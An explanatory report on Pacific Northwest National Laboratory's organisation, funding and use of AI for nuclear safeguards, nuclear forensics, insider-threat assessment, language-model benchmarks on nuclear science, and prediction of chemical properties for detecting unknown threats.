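# Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and AI for Security and Nonproliferation

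## What is PNNL, and how is its AI work for security organised?

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is a US Department of Energy research laboratory in Richland, Washington. Its scientists study chemistry, biology, the Earth and the electricity grid. A large part of the laboratory works on national security, which includes detecting nuclear, chemical and biological threats and protecting computer networks. Researchers in all these fields now use artificial intelligence (AI). PNNL also belongs to the TRAINS Taskforce, where the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) brings together agencies and laboratories to test advanced AI models for national security risks.

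### Ownership and funding

PNNL is one of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The government sets their missions, pays for most of their work and owns most of their facilities, while a contractor employs the staff and manages the research. Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation in Columbus, Ohio, has held the PNNL contract since 1965. According to Battelle's *Managing Monumental Discoveries*, this was its first contract to run a national laboratory. The Department oversees the arrangement through its Pacific Northwest Site Office. It owned 56 of the 88 PNNL buildings and trailers listed in the DOE National Laboratories' *FY23 Lab at a Glance* (2025). Battelle owned 187 acres of the campus land, and PNNL leased about a million square feet of other space.

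PNNL belongs to the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which mainly supports basic research, but the laboratory does other kinds of work too. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, pays PNNL for work in addition to running its own weapons laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Agencies outside the Department can also fund work at PNNL, mostly through agreements called Strategic Partnership Projects. PNNL lists the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense, the National Institutes of Health and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among its sponsors.

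Security appears to account for about half of PNNL's money. PNNL's national security page lists $826 million in funding and 1,234 staff for fiscal year 2026 (US fiscal years end on 30 September). The latest official totals for the whole laboratory, also from PNNL, are $1.66 billion in spending and 6,043 staff for fiscal year 2024, so the comparison is rough. The Department of Energy's annual plan for its science laboratories breaks down PNNL's operating costs by sponsor for fiscal year 2023, when they totalled $1,466.9 million. The Department, including NNSA, covered $1,055.8 million, Homeland Security $98.6 million and other outside sponsors $312.4 million. The 28 percent from outside sponsors, including Homeland Security, is a poor measure of security work because it leaves out NNSA and includes health and environmental agencies.

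National laboratories can also choose some research for themselves. Part of the overhead they charge sponsors pays for this work, which is called Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD). The Department of Energy's *FY 2025 DOE LDRD Report to Congress* (2026) counts 2,648 LDRD projects across the 17 laboratories, at a cost of $1.01 billion, or 4.25 percent of their total cost base. PNNL built part of its AI expertise this way. One LDRD programme applied deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to dozens of science and security problems. PNNL's *Chief Scientist for Artificial Intelligence* credits the programme with significantly increasing AI publications and bringing in new specialists.

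The drawback is that overhead shrinks when sponsors spend less. Steven Ashby, then PNNL's director, gave this reason for cutting costs in an August 2025 memo telling staff that the laboratory planned to eliminate 130 posts, about 90 of them filled. E&E News' *DOE lab to slash 130 jobs as Trump budget cuts loom* made the memo public. Deborah Gracio succeeded Ashby on 1 October 2025 and remains director. She was previously PNNL's associate director for national security and had worked at the laboratory for 35 years, according to Battelle's *Deborah Gracio Selected to Lead Pacific Northwest National Laboratory*.

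### From plutonium production to nonproliferation

PNNL's nuclear expertise goes back to Hanford, the federal site near Richland that made plutonium for the Manhattan Project and then for the Cold War arsenal. General Electric ran the site for the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Department of Energy. By the mid-1960s the Commission had met the military's requirements for nuclear weapons, and it went on to shut all but one of Hanford's production reactors. Richland had few other employers. PNNL's *Origins of the Richland Campus* recounts that the Commission and local leaders responded by splitting up the single Hanford contract to diversify the work. Battelle won the research part and took over the Hanford Laboratories, with about 1,800 staff and a budget of roughly $20 million, which became Pacific Northwest Laboratory. The encyclopedia entry *Pacific Northwest National Laboratory*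 says "National" was added in 1995.

Knowing how to make plutonium helps in detecting someone else's attempt to make it, because both require understanding what happens to uranium fuel in a reactor, how chemists extract the plutonium and what traces the process leaves. PNNL still handles such material. The Department of Energy says staff in PNNL's Radiochemical Processing Laboratory can work with anything from micrograms to kilograms of fissionable material. NNSA's nonproliferation research office and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body, rely on PNNL's radiochemistry when they develop new detection systems.

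Nuclear nonproliferation means efforts to stop more states or groups from getting nuclear weapons, or the materials and technology to make them. PNNL's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* uses a broader definition that includes discouraging nuclear-armed countries from adding to their arsenals. Much of the work is practical. For example, at the end of the Cold War, PNNL staff helped governments in former Soviet states secure nuclear materials that were vulnerable to theft.

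Safeguards are the part of nonproliferation that uses inspections, measurements and accounting to check that nobody diverts declared nuclear material to weapons. For instance, inspectors wipe surfaces inside a nuclear facility, and laboratories then analyse the particles on the wipes. The laboratories must calibrate their instruments with particles of known composition. Savannah River National Laboratory leads a project to make such particles from uranium and plutonium, and the DOE National Laboratories name PNNL as one of the project's three partners.

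### The Center for AI and the Generative AI investment

The Center for AI @PNNL, announced in December 2023, coordinates AI work across the laboratory. Its director, Court Corley, told GeekWire it was a "virtual research hub" for existing groups. He estimated that one-fifth of PNNL's scientists and engineers were using AI, and the center was to help set priorities for infrastructure, tools and training. PNNL now says the center pursues its own research agenda, recruits and trains staff, advises projects, gives them access to computing infrastructure and manages partnerships with other institutions.

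Corley has worked at PNNL since he finished a doctorate in computer science in 2009. His background is in data science and biosurveillance, the use of data to spot disease outbreaks. He is still both director of the center and PNNL's chief scientist for AI. PNNL's leadership page lists him with Quentin Kreilmann as deputy director and Cahley Jaekel as operations lead. PNNL (2026) used the chief scientist title in May, and PNNL's main AI page, which carries news from November 2026, also uses it.

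Corley also launched a programme called Generative AI for Science, Energy, and Security. Generative AI produces text, images or other material. The most familiar type is the large language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. PNNL's team page lists Nathan Hodas, a machine learning researcher who arrived in 2014, as "investment lead". The chief scientist is Tom Grimes, a data scientist in the National Security Directorate who studies how to apply large language models and characterise their behaviour. Paul Rigor and Scott Godwin lead the work on cloud and high-performance computing. The page is undated, so Hodas's title is less certain than Corley's, but he is still active in PNNL's AI leadership, since he has a named role in the Genesis Mission.

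In a 2024 interview with FedScoop, a news site on government technology, Corley said that the national laboratories, besides building and applying AI models, should secure them and evaluate whether they could expose information useful for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Security agencies most urgently need to evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because a new model may have dangerous abilities that earlier models lacked.

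### The Genesis Mission

PNNL's largest external AI commitment is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. PNNL's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) describes it as an attempt to join the 17 national laboratories, industry and universities in one "discovery platform". This involves connecting supercomputers, scientific instruments and their data to AI systems that can interpret results and propose the next experiment.

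The mission has five parts, and PNNL co-leads the one that develops AI models, according to PNNL's *Genesis Mission*. Much of that work takes place in the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), where Corley is deputy director and Hodas co-leads baseline AI research. PNNL's *ModCon Projects* says the laboratory contributes to six of the consortium's seed projects. PNNL staff also lead the effort to connect commercial cloud services to the American Science Cloud, the computing platform ModCon depends on.

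Most of the Genesis research that PNNL has announced concerns energy and basic science. When the Department made its first-phase awards on 22 July 2026, it chose PNNL to lead 16 projects and take part in 26 others. The 16 projects listed by PNNL (2026) include tuning quantum computers, planning the power grid, predicting seasonal weather and growing algae. A few involve nuclear topics, such as waste cleanup, underground uranium recovery and monitoring molten salt reactors. None of the 16 has a stated aim of detecting weapons or proliferation.

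The clearest security project is Autonomous Characterization of Materials Across Scales, which PNNL (2026) described in February. It serves NNSA's programme to modernise the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA wants faster manufacturing methods, but it must first show that the resulting materials behave like the old ones, which requires close study of many samples. PNNL is building a system in which AI agents, programs that choose and carry out steps towards a goal, operate a scanning electron microscope. The system images a sample, analyses the images, decides which data to collect next and repeats the cycle with little or no human help.

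Aaron Luttman, who leads the work, said that PNNL had processed fewer than 10 samples of one important uranium alloy in three years, and that by the end of the project it would analyse 10 every three months. Meeting that target would increase the rate at least twelvefold, but faster analysis is only useful if the automated results are as reliable as an expert's. The project also supports the US arsenal directly, so it differs from nonproliferation work, although both draw on the same knowledge of uranium and plutonium.

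### Rules for the laboratory's own use of generative AI

Employees at a laboratory that holds sensitive data can leak it by pasting it into a public chatbot. *Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wants to curb AI's worst side effects*, a 2024 FedScoop interview, is the fullest public account of how PNNL dealt with this risk. The laboratory set up an internal equivalent of ChatGPT that used OpenAI models, including GPT-4, through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Staff could experiment there in a secure "sandbox" that kept their data from outsiders and from being used to train other models. They had to complete an onboarding programme before using the tools. By the time of the interview, about 2,000 people, roughly a third of the staff, had received AI training, and PNNL had funded 25 seed projects over the previous year.

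PNNL decided not to ban outside tools. Kreilmann reasoned that staff who had good tools inside the laboratory would not feel compelled to go elsewhere. IT staff worked to reduce the use of riskier services, and managers revised the guidance as new federal and state documents appeared. PNNL also packaged its onboarding programme for other laboratories. It was looking into open-source models for possible use on systems without an internet connection.

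Kreilmann said that fewer people were using the risky services, but he gave no numbers in the published interview. His account also reflects the situation in 2024. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden administration's October 2023 executive order on AI, which had helped shape the guidance. PNNL now says Kreilmann drives AI strategy, adoption and governance across the organisation, but its description does not include the current rules.

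### Classified and unpublished work

PNNL cannot publish some of its security research. US law has restricted information about the design of nuclear weapons, and the production of the plutonium and enriched uranium used in them, since 1946. Other work is unclassified but still sensitive. A full description of a detection method would help a smuggler or a weapons programme work out what to hide, and a detailed report on how an AI model gave dangerous advice could serve as instructions. Corley told FedScoop that PNNL did not want to expose capabilities that could give harmful skills to others.

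PNNL's national security research produces fewer publications per staff member than the laboratory as a whole. PNNL counts 231 peer-reviewed publications from this research in fiscal year 2026, or about 19 for every 100 staff. The whole laboratory produced 2,005 in fiscal year 2024, or about 33 for every 100. The gap is wider relative to funding, at roughly 28 papers per $100 million for security and 121 for the whole laboratory. Secrecy is probably not the only cause, because security staff also build equipment, install it abroad and train the people who use it, and this work doesn't normally lead to journal articles. The figures do not separate it from classified research.

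The published studies available to outsiders are therefore a selection, and may not be typical. Readers can usually examine a paper's method, data and error rate under test conditions. They can seldom learn from it whether an agency adopted the method, or how it performed on real cases that the developers had not prepared. PNNL writes that its AI methods and software are "making a difference in operational environments across the United States government", but it gives no measure of that difference, such as threats found, false alarms or hours of analysts' time saved.

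## How does PNNL use AI to detect nuclear proliferation and analyse nuclear material?

PNNL researchers have built AI tools to detect missing plutonium at a simulated plant, answer questions about nuclear documents and infer from microscope images how a uranium sample was made. In 2025 they reported using AI to plan the chemical analysis of debris from a nuclear explosion. Some of these tools would help the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body whose inspectors apply nuclear safeguards. Others support nuclear forensics, the analysis of nuclear material or debris to find out what it is and where it came from. Inspectors and forensic analysts have more data than they can study by hand, but very few confirmed cases of proliferation to learn from.

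### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

When real cases are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agency screens 100,000 trade records a year, 10 of which come from a secret weapons programme. Its detector flags 99 percent of the real cases and 1 percent of the innocent records. It will flag about 10 real cases and 1,000 innocent records, so only about one alarm in 100 will be genuine. If each alarm takes two hours to check, analysts will need about 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year, to find those 10 cases.

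In general, let p be the share of records that are real cases, s the share of real cases that the detector catches, and f the share of innocent records that it flags. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When real cases are a tiny share of the records (p), the false-alarm rate (f) matters most. Cutting f from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise the share of alarms that are genuine from 1 percent to about 9 percent, while raising the detection rate (s) from 99 to 100 percent would hardly change it. Overall accuracy is misleading because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99 percent of the records correctly.

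Rarity also makes s and f hard to measure, because developers have few real cases to test on. They usually have to simulate some.

### Looking for missing plutonium

PNNL's *Detecting Nuclear Threats with Artificial Reasoning* (2022) presents three projects. One concerns reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel to recover uranium and plutonium for reuse in reactors. A state could divert some of the plutonium to weapons.

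To check such a plant, inspectors add the plutonium that entered during a period to the opening inventory, then subtract what left and what remains. The difference, called material unaccounted for, should be zero but rarely is, because of measurement errors. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a possible nuclear explosive. In a plant that handled 8,000 kg a year, a 1 percent uncertainty in the balance would be 80 kg, ten times that amount.

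Inspectors can reduce the error by calculating the material balance more often and measuring more precisely. The most precise measurements require laboratory analysis that destroys the samples. Grimes, Wilson and colleagues note in *Neural Assessment Of Non-destructive Assay For Material Accountancy* (2021) that the IAEA often has to collect dozens of small samples to verify a plant.

Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2021), in *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards*, tested whether machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, could detect losses of nuclear material with cheaper, less precise instruments. Sandia National Laboratories led the study, and PNNL's contributors included Benjamin Wilson, a former IAEA inspector. Data from working plants are hard to get, so the team used Sandia's simulation of a reprocessing plant. Each dataset contained about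 100 simulated operating years of 270 days, with hourly values for five radioactive isotopes at each measurement point. The researchers used the isotopes' masses, with realistic errors added, because simulating the radiation readings would have taken too much computing.

In the first of the method's two stages, neural networks learned how three areas of the plant normally behave and predicted the next instrument readings. For the columns that separate out the plutonium, the network used the previous 200 hours of data. A diversion should make the actual readings differ from the predictions.

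In the second stage, an algorithm called an isolation forest checked whether the prediction errors were unusual. It splits the data at random repeatedly and counts the splits needed to separate one point from the rest. Unusual points need fewer splits. Since even normal operation produces some odd readings, the system raised an alarm only when it had classed enough recent hours as abnormal, for instance 10 of the last 15. The system needed no examples of diversion for training, which is a major advantage because real examples are scarce.

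Shoman and colleagues compared this system with a standard statistical test on four simulated diversions, with both methods tuned to a 5 percent false alarm probability. The new system did better only when the sensors were calibrated against each other so that they all shared the same bias. If one sensor read 1 percent high and another 2 percent low, as can happen when operators calibrate them separately, the system did worse than the standard test and missed most diversions in most scenarios. Mismatched sensors can hide a loss because the system compares readings from different parts of the plant.

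The researchers found other obstacles too:

- Detection got worse with less than the 100 operating years of training data, especially for the harder scenarios. Both stages needed their own data, which doubled the requirement.
- After a harmless disturbance, the predictions stayed poor even when the disturbance had ended, so the networks would probably need retraining.
- Several alarm rules gave the same 5 percent false alarm probability, but the choice between them changed detection of the most abrupt diversion by 23 percent.
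- The team expected a system trained on one plant to work poorly at another, even one of the same type.

PNNL called the results encouraging, though Wilson thought it unlikely that anyone would use the approach soon. An earlier PNNL system, the Multi-Isotope Process Monitor, was tested under more realistic conditions. Its developers used gamma-ray readings from H-Canyon, a working reprocessing plant in South Carolina, and detected small, gradual losses, but the diversions were hypothetical.

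A plant's operator might also falsify the data. Grimes, Otto and Wilson (2022) point out in *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing* that inspectors make little use of operators' data, partly because they cannot easily rule out tampering. Machine learning might help to reveal false data, but a detector that assumes the readings are genuine would be easy to fool.

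### Searching documents for signs of proliferation

IAEA analysts read many research papers to check whether a country's nuclear work matches its declarations. PNNL built AJAX (Artificial Judgement Assistance from teXt) to speed up this work. An analyst asks a question, and the tool returns an answer and documents that may support it. AJAX builds on BERT, an early Google language model that can fill in missing words. BERT contained little information about nuclear technology, so the PNNL team trained it further.

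The team made up the facts that the model had to learn so that they could control the test. They inserted sentences linking nuclear equipment to people and places into paragraphs from a public reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia, then gave the model statements to complete. One statement left out the place where someone had made a bellows seal. The model gave the inserted answer, "Boston", with a probability of 84 percent, while the original BERT's best guess was "Mt". The experiment showed that extra training could teach a model new facts, but it did not involve real evidence of proliferation.

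A separate test compared two ways of finding the paragraph that contained the answer. On 182 ordinary questions, a simple comparison of word frequencies and a newer neural method each ranked the right paragraph first 91 percent of the time. On 85 questions about the planted facts, word frequencies scored 100 percent and the neural method 82 percent. However, 32 of the 160 paragraphs were correct for each of these 85 questions, so a random choice would have succeeded 20 percent of the time.

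PNNL researchers also trained a language model to identify papers about the nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium production to waste. In *NukeLM*, Burke, Pazdernik and colleagues (2021) gave an existing model further training on abstracts from the Department of Energy's research database before teaching it this task. The training on abstracts raised the model's best accuracy in one comparison only slightly, from about 95.5 to 95.7 percent. Such a model could shorten an analyst's reading list, but most research on the fuel cycle is innocent, so identifying it does not by itself reveal a weapons programme.

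### Tracing uranium and analysing debris

When police seize nuclear material, investigators need to know where it came from, because more of it may be missing. The way a factory makes uranium compounds affects the shape and texture of the particles. Elizabeth Jurrus of PNNL compared this to two people baking different-looking cookies from the same recipe.

In *Uranium Oxide Synthetic Pathway Discernment through Unsupervised Morphological Analysis*, Girard, Hagen and colleagues (2021) used electron microscope images of uranium ore concentrates, the powders that mills make from uranium ore. According to PNNL, the University of Utah built the image library, and the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore laboratories also collaborated. A neural network learned a limited set of visual patterns without expert labels, then described each image by how often each pattern appeared. Analysts could compare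 an unknown sample's pattern frequencies with those in the library.

The researchers used the fingerprints to identify the processing chemical and type of concentrate with 81.8 percent accuracy, about as well as the best methods that need labelled images. They identified the temperature at which the producer had heated the material with 74.4 percent accuracy. These results are accurate enough to help investigators decide where to look first, but an error rate of nearly one in five is far too high for accusing a country.

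The fingerprints also revealed the microscope's magnification 76 percent of the time. If one laboratory photographed most samples of a certain type at the same magnification, a classifier might learn to recognise the microscope settings rather than the sample type. *Review of multi-faceted morphologic signatures of actinide process materials* (McDonald, Sentz and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from Utah, Los Alamos, PNNL and elsewhere, surveyed the use of particle shape in forensics.

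Debris from a nuclear explosion is harder to analyse because it contains much of the periodic table, often with several chemical forms of the same element. Chemists typically dissolve it in a liquid such as nitric acid and separate the components step by step, working quickly and under high radiation. PNNL's *Scientists Investigate Use of AI to Speed Analysis of Nuclear Materials* (2025) describes a modelling study, led by the radiochemist Nic Uhnak, that aims to shorten this process.

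Uhnak's team started with a list of chemical forms the debris would probably contain. They used AI and chemical simulations to calculate properties such as stability constants, which measure how strongly ions and molecules bind. The results help chemists decide which separations to try and in what order. Researchers can explore far more combinations this way than they could in a laboratory, but chemists must still carry out the chosen experiments.

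The calculations ran on 230 Nvidia H100 chips in Microsoft's cloud, but they covered just one step of a long analysis. Uhnak called the paper "a baby step", and PNNL did not say how many hours the method might save. The study was one of 45 projects under the laboratory's generative AI programme.

### Why NNSA wanted explainable AI

Explainable AI is research into how AI systems reach their results. PNNL's *Explainable AI* (2021) quotes Angie Sheffield, who managed data science for NNSA's nonproliferation research office, as saying that people who make national security decisions demand transparency from the technologies they use. Mark Greaves, a PNNL scientist, said that Amazon has huge amounts of data on its customers and does little harm if it recommends a lawn mower to the wrong person. In contrast, he said, a mistaken estimate of whether a country has a nuclear weapon is much more serious,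 and there are few past cases to train an AI system on. Greaves wanted explanations so that experts could check the system's conclusions and make up for gaps in its training.

A good explanation shows an analyst which measurements or documents most affected the result, which can make alarms much faster to check. In the invented example above, if explanations cut the time per alarm from two hours to five minutes, checking the 1,000 false alarms would take about 83 hours instead of 2,000. Explanations can also reveal that a model relies on an irrelevant clue, such as a microscope's magnification.

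An explanation cannot prove that a model's conclusion is right. It may correctly identify the reading that set off an alarm even though someone falsified that reading. It also does not solve the shortage of real cases or training data. Some explanations do not reflect how the model reached its answer. AJAX, for example, finds its supporting documents in a separate search, so an analyst can check whether a document supports the answer but not whether the model used it.

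### Testing what language models know about nuclear science

*Nuclear QA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023) introduced a PNNL test of 100 questions. To test whether language models understood nuclear science or could only find answers in a passage of text, experts wrote the questions from scratch. They rated 31 as easy, 33 as medium and 36 as hard. Three-quarters needed only a short answer, such as the number of neutrons in a uranium-238 atom. Others were more open, such as why some reactor designs include poison rods, which absorb neutrons.

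An expert scored each answer from 1 (nonsense) to 5 (fully correct). Automatic scoring would have produced some absurd results. For example, a program that counts matching letters might give half marks to "H" as the symbol for helium (He).

The team tested four models. Llama 2 gave the most fully correct answers, with 27, followed by Galactica with 16, Flan-T5 with 13 and UnifiedQA with 5. Flan-T5 had the highest average score, because half its answers were wrong but related to the question. Llama 2 also gave 32 nonsensical answers, some of which were imaginary conversations between people with real Twitter usernames.

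These results are now out of date. Even in 2023 they were weak evidence about the best models, since the largest model tested had only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and GPT-4 was already available.

In June 2026, Los Alamos National Laboratory produced a larger successor, *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026), with 1,239 questions based on a single nuclear engineering textbook. Of these, 750 are true-or-false or yes-or-no questions, 206 are calculations and 283 need a few words in reply. Some came from experts and the textbook's exercises. An older language model, Llama 3 70B, wrote others, and the researchers removed faulty ones by hand. Another language model judges the short written answers. Programs score the rest, and count a calculation as correct if it is within 15 percent of the expected number.

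| Model | True/false or yes/no | Calculations | Short written answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9% | 72.3% | 81.0% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2% | 66.5% | 82.3% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.0% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 70.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 3.1% | 51.6% | 35.5% |

The table shows five of the nine models that Yuchi and colleagues tested. The top three are practically tied overall, and the largest differences are in the calculations. The scores for true-or-false questions are less impressive than they look, because guessing would get about half right.

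However, the test may underestimate the better models. In the sample calculation, the model must work out how much natural uranium is needed to make enriched fuel containing 1 kg of uranium-235, and give only a number, without reasoning. The expected answer is 200 kg, but the correct amount depends on how much uranium-235 the enrichment plant leaves in its waste, which the question does not specify. A model could therefore lose marks for a reasonable assumption. The two benchmarks also use different questions and scoring, so the rise from 27 to 79 percent is not a precise measure of progress.

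Both benchmarks test nuclear knowledge, not the ability to cause harm. Someone trying to build a weapon would face practical problems that textbooks do not cover, and a model that does badly on these benchmarks might still help with one of those problems. NNSA's work with Anthropic on a classifier for nuclear conversations addresses misuse more directly.

### Protecting nuclear sites from theft and sabotage

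Nuclear security, unlike safeguards, means protecting material and facilities from thieves and saboteurs, including people who work there. PNNL contributed to two reports on AI for NNSA's Office of International Nuclear Security, which helps other countries do this. Both are dated September 2025, but PNNL posted them in May 2026.

In *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025) asked 15 experts what the office should do about AI. The experts came from the Oak Ridge, Sandia, Savannah River and Idaho laboratories, not PNNL. They filled in a questionnaire, some as a group, and joined two discussions in August 2025. Their answers are informed opinions and do not show how well any system works.

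The experts prioritized three uses: monitoring physical security, defending facilities' computer networks and detecting insider threats. AI could, for example, help guards watch video feeds and assess alarms. Several experts were most worried about insiders. They cited the 2014 sabotage of the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium as evidence that badge records and security cameras are not enough.

Opinion on large language models was more divided. Some experts wanted them to summarise documents or invent attack scenarios for training exercises, while one saw no clear use for them. The experts' concerns included false information, models from hostile countries and the use of commercial systems that hadn't been tested for nuclear security. Baweja and colleagues report that only one expert wanted the office to develop its own AI tools. The others generally preferred it to share knowledge and help partners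 evaluate existing products. The report also proposes a shared testbed where countries, regulators and reactor companies could try out AI security systems.

Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, looked more closely at the danger from employees. Insiders already have access and may know how to avoid security measures. The report groups the possible uses of AI into six types:

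- checking identities and documents
- assessing whether people are trustworthy
- spotting unusual behaviour
- detecting tiredness, drink or drugs
- controlling access and patrolling sites
- finding irregularities in nuclear material accounts

AI can monitor many sources of data continuously, but it can also expose private information, treat some groups unfairly and give attackers a new target. Staff may also trust it too much. Because so few insider cases are known, developers must often judge performance by substitute measures, which may not reflect how well the AI works in practice.

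Baweja and colleagues say that organisations should never use AI to predict who will become an insider threat. They argue that real cases are so rare, as in the trade records example, that most of the people a system flagged would be innocent, and that a false accusation could ruin a career. They would let AI provide information to trained evaluators, who would make the decision.

That line is hard to draw in practice. The report's list of uses includes software that gives applicants or employees a risk score based on criminal, financial and employment records. Such a score is close to a prediction, even if a person makes the final decision. The report acknowledges that trustworthiness is subjective and that there is little objective data on insiders. An evaluator would therefore have trouble telling whether a high score was deserved.

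Material accounting raises fewer of these problems because it concerns plutonium and uranium more than people. AI could learn the normal pattern of transactions at a site and flag departures from it, including thefts of small amounts over a long period. Baweja and colleagues recommend testing such systems against both sudden and gradual diversions, and requiring them to show which patterns triggered an alert. They also advise sites to keep using traditional accounting methods alongside the AI.

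## How does PNNL use computation and AI to recognise unknown chemical and biological threats?

Most methods of detecting chemical and biological threats compare a sample with a library or list of known threats, so they can miss a new one. PNNL researchers use computers to predict how molecules will behave in laboratory instruments, so that chemists can identify drugs and poisons that nobody has catalogued. In biology, they propose to recognise a dangerous organism by its effects on the body instead. The work is defensive and separate from government tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology.

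Chemical reference libraries cover less than 1 percent of known molecules, according to *Deep learning to generate in silico chemical property libraries and candidate molecules* (Colby, Nuñez and colleagues, 2019). To add a compound, a laboratory normally has to obtain a pure sample and measure it, but most compounds are not for sale and many are hard to make.

Biological tests have a similar limit. PCR, the method behind most laboratory tests for COVID-19, copies a stretch of genetic material that the test's designers chose in advance. Antibody tests also look for particular targets. Lin, Torres and colleagues (2023) point out in *Computational and Systems Biology Advances to Enable Bioagent Agnostic Signatures* that the virus that causes COVID-19 was not on any threat list before the outbreak, although scientists had warned about coronaviruses.

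### Measuring a molecule's mass and shape

Chemists often identify small molecules by mass spectrometry. The instrument gives the molecules an electric charge, which turns them into ions, and measures each ion's mass-to-charge ratio. In tandem mass spectrometry, the instrument then selects ions with one ratio, breaks them apart by colliding them with a gas, and measures the fragments. This produces a spectrum, a chart of how many fragments there are at each ratio. Chemists search a library for a similar spectrum, but the same molecule can give different spectra on different instruments or at different collision energies.

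Chemists can't separate isomers by mass alone, because isomers contain the same atoms in different arrangements. Ion mobility spectrometry helps because it depends on the size and shape of the ions. An electric field pulls the ions through a gas, and a bulky ion hits more gas molecules than a compact one, so it travels more slowly. Chemists use the travel time to calculate the collision cross section, roughly the area the ion presents to the gas.

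PNNL's ion mobility device, SLIM (structures for lossless ion manipulations), is about the size of a very thin laptop. It sends ions round a track for 9 to more than 55 metres. Similar ions drift further apart over a longer path.

### Predicting what the libraries lack

PNNL's m/q Initiative, named after mass divided by charge, aims to calculate such measurements from a molecule's structure. Chemists could then compare an unknown substance with predictions for compounds that no laboratory has measured. PNNL has described the initiative, led by the biomedical scientist Thomas Metz, as a five-year, $12 million investment. PNNL invited the Department of Homeland Security's Chemical Security Analysis Center to join the review board, and the center called the projects "high risk, but very high reward".

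AI is only part of the initiative. PNNL's *Research and Development Approach* divides the research into ionisation, separation and detection, molecular modelling, and statistics and machine learning. Seven of the 21 projects PNNL lists include machine learning or deep learning in their stated aims or methods. Most of the others build instruments, simulate the physics of ions or develop conventional software.

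One machine-learning project predicts fragment spectra. In *QC-GN2oMS2*, Overstreet, King and colleagues (2024) used a graph neural network, which treats a molecule as a network of atoms joined by bonds. They also gave the model information about the bonds from quantum chemistry. The most useful was the energy needed to break each bond, which makes sense because weak bonds tend to break first.

The team scored the predictions by cosine similarity. If a and b are the lists of peak heights in the predicted and measured spectra, the score is:

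Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Identical spectra score 1, and spectra with no peaks in common score 0. The model scored 0.462 with the bond energies and 0.437 without any bond information, an improvement of about 6 percent. Both scores are low, since a prediction that included only one of a real spectrum's four equally tall peaks would score 0.5. Poor predictions can still be useful if the right molecule matches better than the alternatives, but the similarity score does not measure that.

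*FIORA*, a paper on a competing method, criticises QC-GN2oMS2 and several similar models for summarising the whole molecule in one set of numbers before predicting the spectrum, which discards some of the detail about which atoms are next to which. In *Advancing the Prediction of MS/MS Spectra using Machine Learning*, the PNNL team of Nguyen, Overstreet and colleagues (2024) warns that generic benchmarks give misleading accuracy scores. They recommend cleaning up the datasets, working more closely with laboratory chemists and predicting spectra only at sufficiently high collision energies. At low energies many molecules barely break, so a model could probably score well just by predicting the unbroken ion.

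A simpler statistical method has produced a clearer practical gain. King, Overstreet and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation of MS/MS Libraries with Spectral Interpolation for Improved Identification*, filled in spectra at collision energies that a library lacked. From three measured spectra of a molecule, their method extracts three patterns of peaks, b₁, b₂ and b₃. It then estimates the spectrum at a new energy e as a weighted sum:

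f₁(e)b₁ + f₂(e)b₂ + f₃(e)b₃

The weights f are known at the three measured energies, and the method draws straight lines between those values. For capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot, the researchers used spectra at 10, 20 and 40 electronvolts to estimate those at 15 and 30. On large datasets, the additional spectra increased correct identifications by about 10 percent. The method works only between the measured energies. It also works only for molecules already in the library, so it cannot identify a new drug.

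King and colleagues note that fields with strict legal standards may not accept computed spectra as confirmation, so even an accurate predicted library might not be enough for a prosecution. In such cases, a forensic chemist could use a prediction to decide what to look for but would still need a real reference sample.

### How precise a prediction has to be

Predicted collision cross sections are much closer to the measured values. Colby and colleagues built DarkChem, a neural network that compresses a molecule's structure into 128 numbers and uses them to predict its mass-to-charge ratio and collision cross section. PNNL and the National Institutes of Health funded DarkChem separately from the m/q Initiative.

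Because few molecules have measured cross sections, the team trained DarkChem in three stages. The first used 53 million structures, whose mass-to-charge ratios are easy to calculate. The second used about 609,000 molecules with cross sections from physics simulations. Only the third used laboratory measurements, 403 of them for the main type of ion.

The final network's average error was 3.0 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for the physics simulations. It made a prediction in milliseconds on a laptop, while a simulation took hours of supercomputer time. Colby and colleagues also tested DarkChem on mixtures from an Environmental Protection Agency trial that hid the contents from participating laboratories. For 62 compounds that PNNL had already identified correctly by other means, the average errors were 2.6 to 2.8 percent.

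DarkChem has an important limitation for security work. The team trained it only on molecules made of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen, phosphorus and sulphur. This excludes chemical weapons that contain fluorine or chlorine, such as sarin and mustard gas. Researchers would have to retrain the network to cover them.

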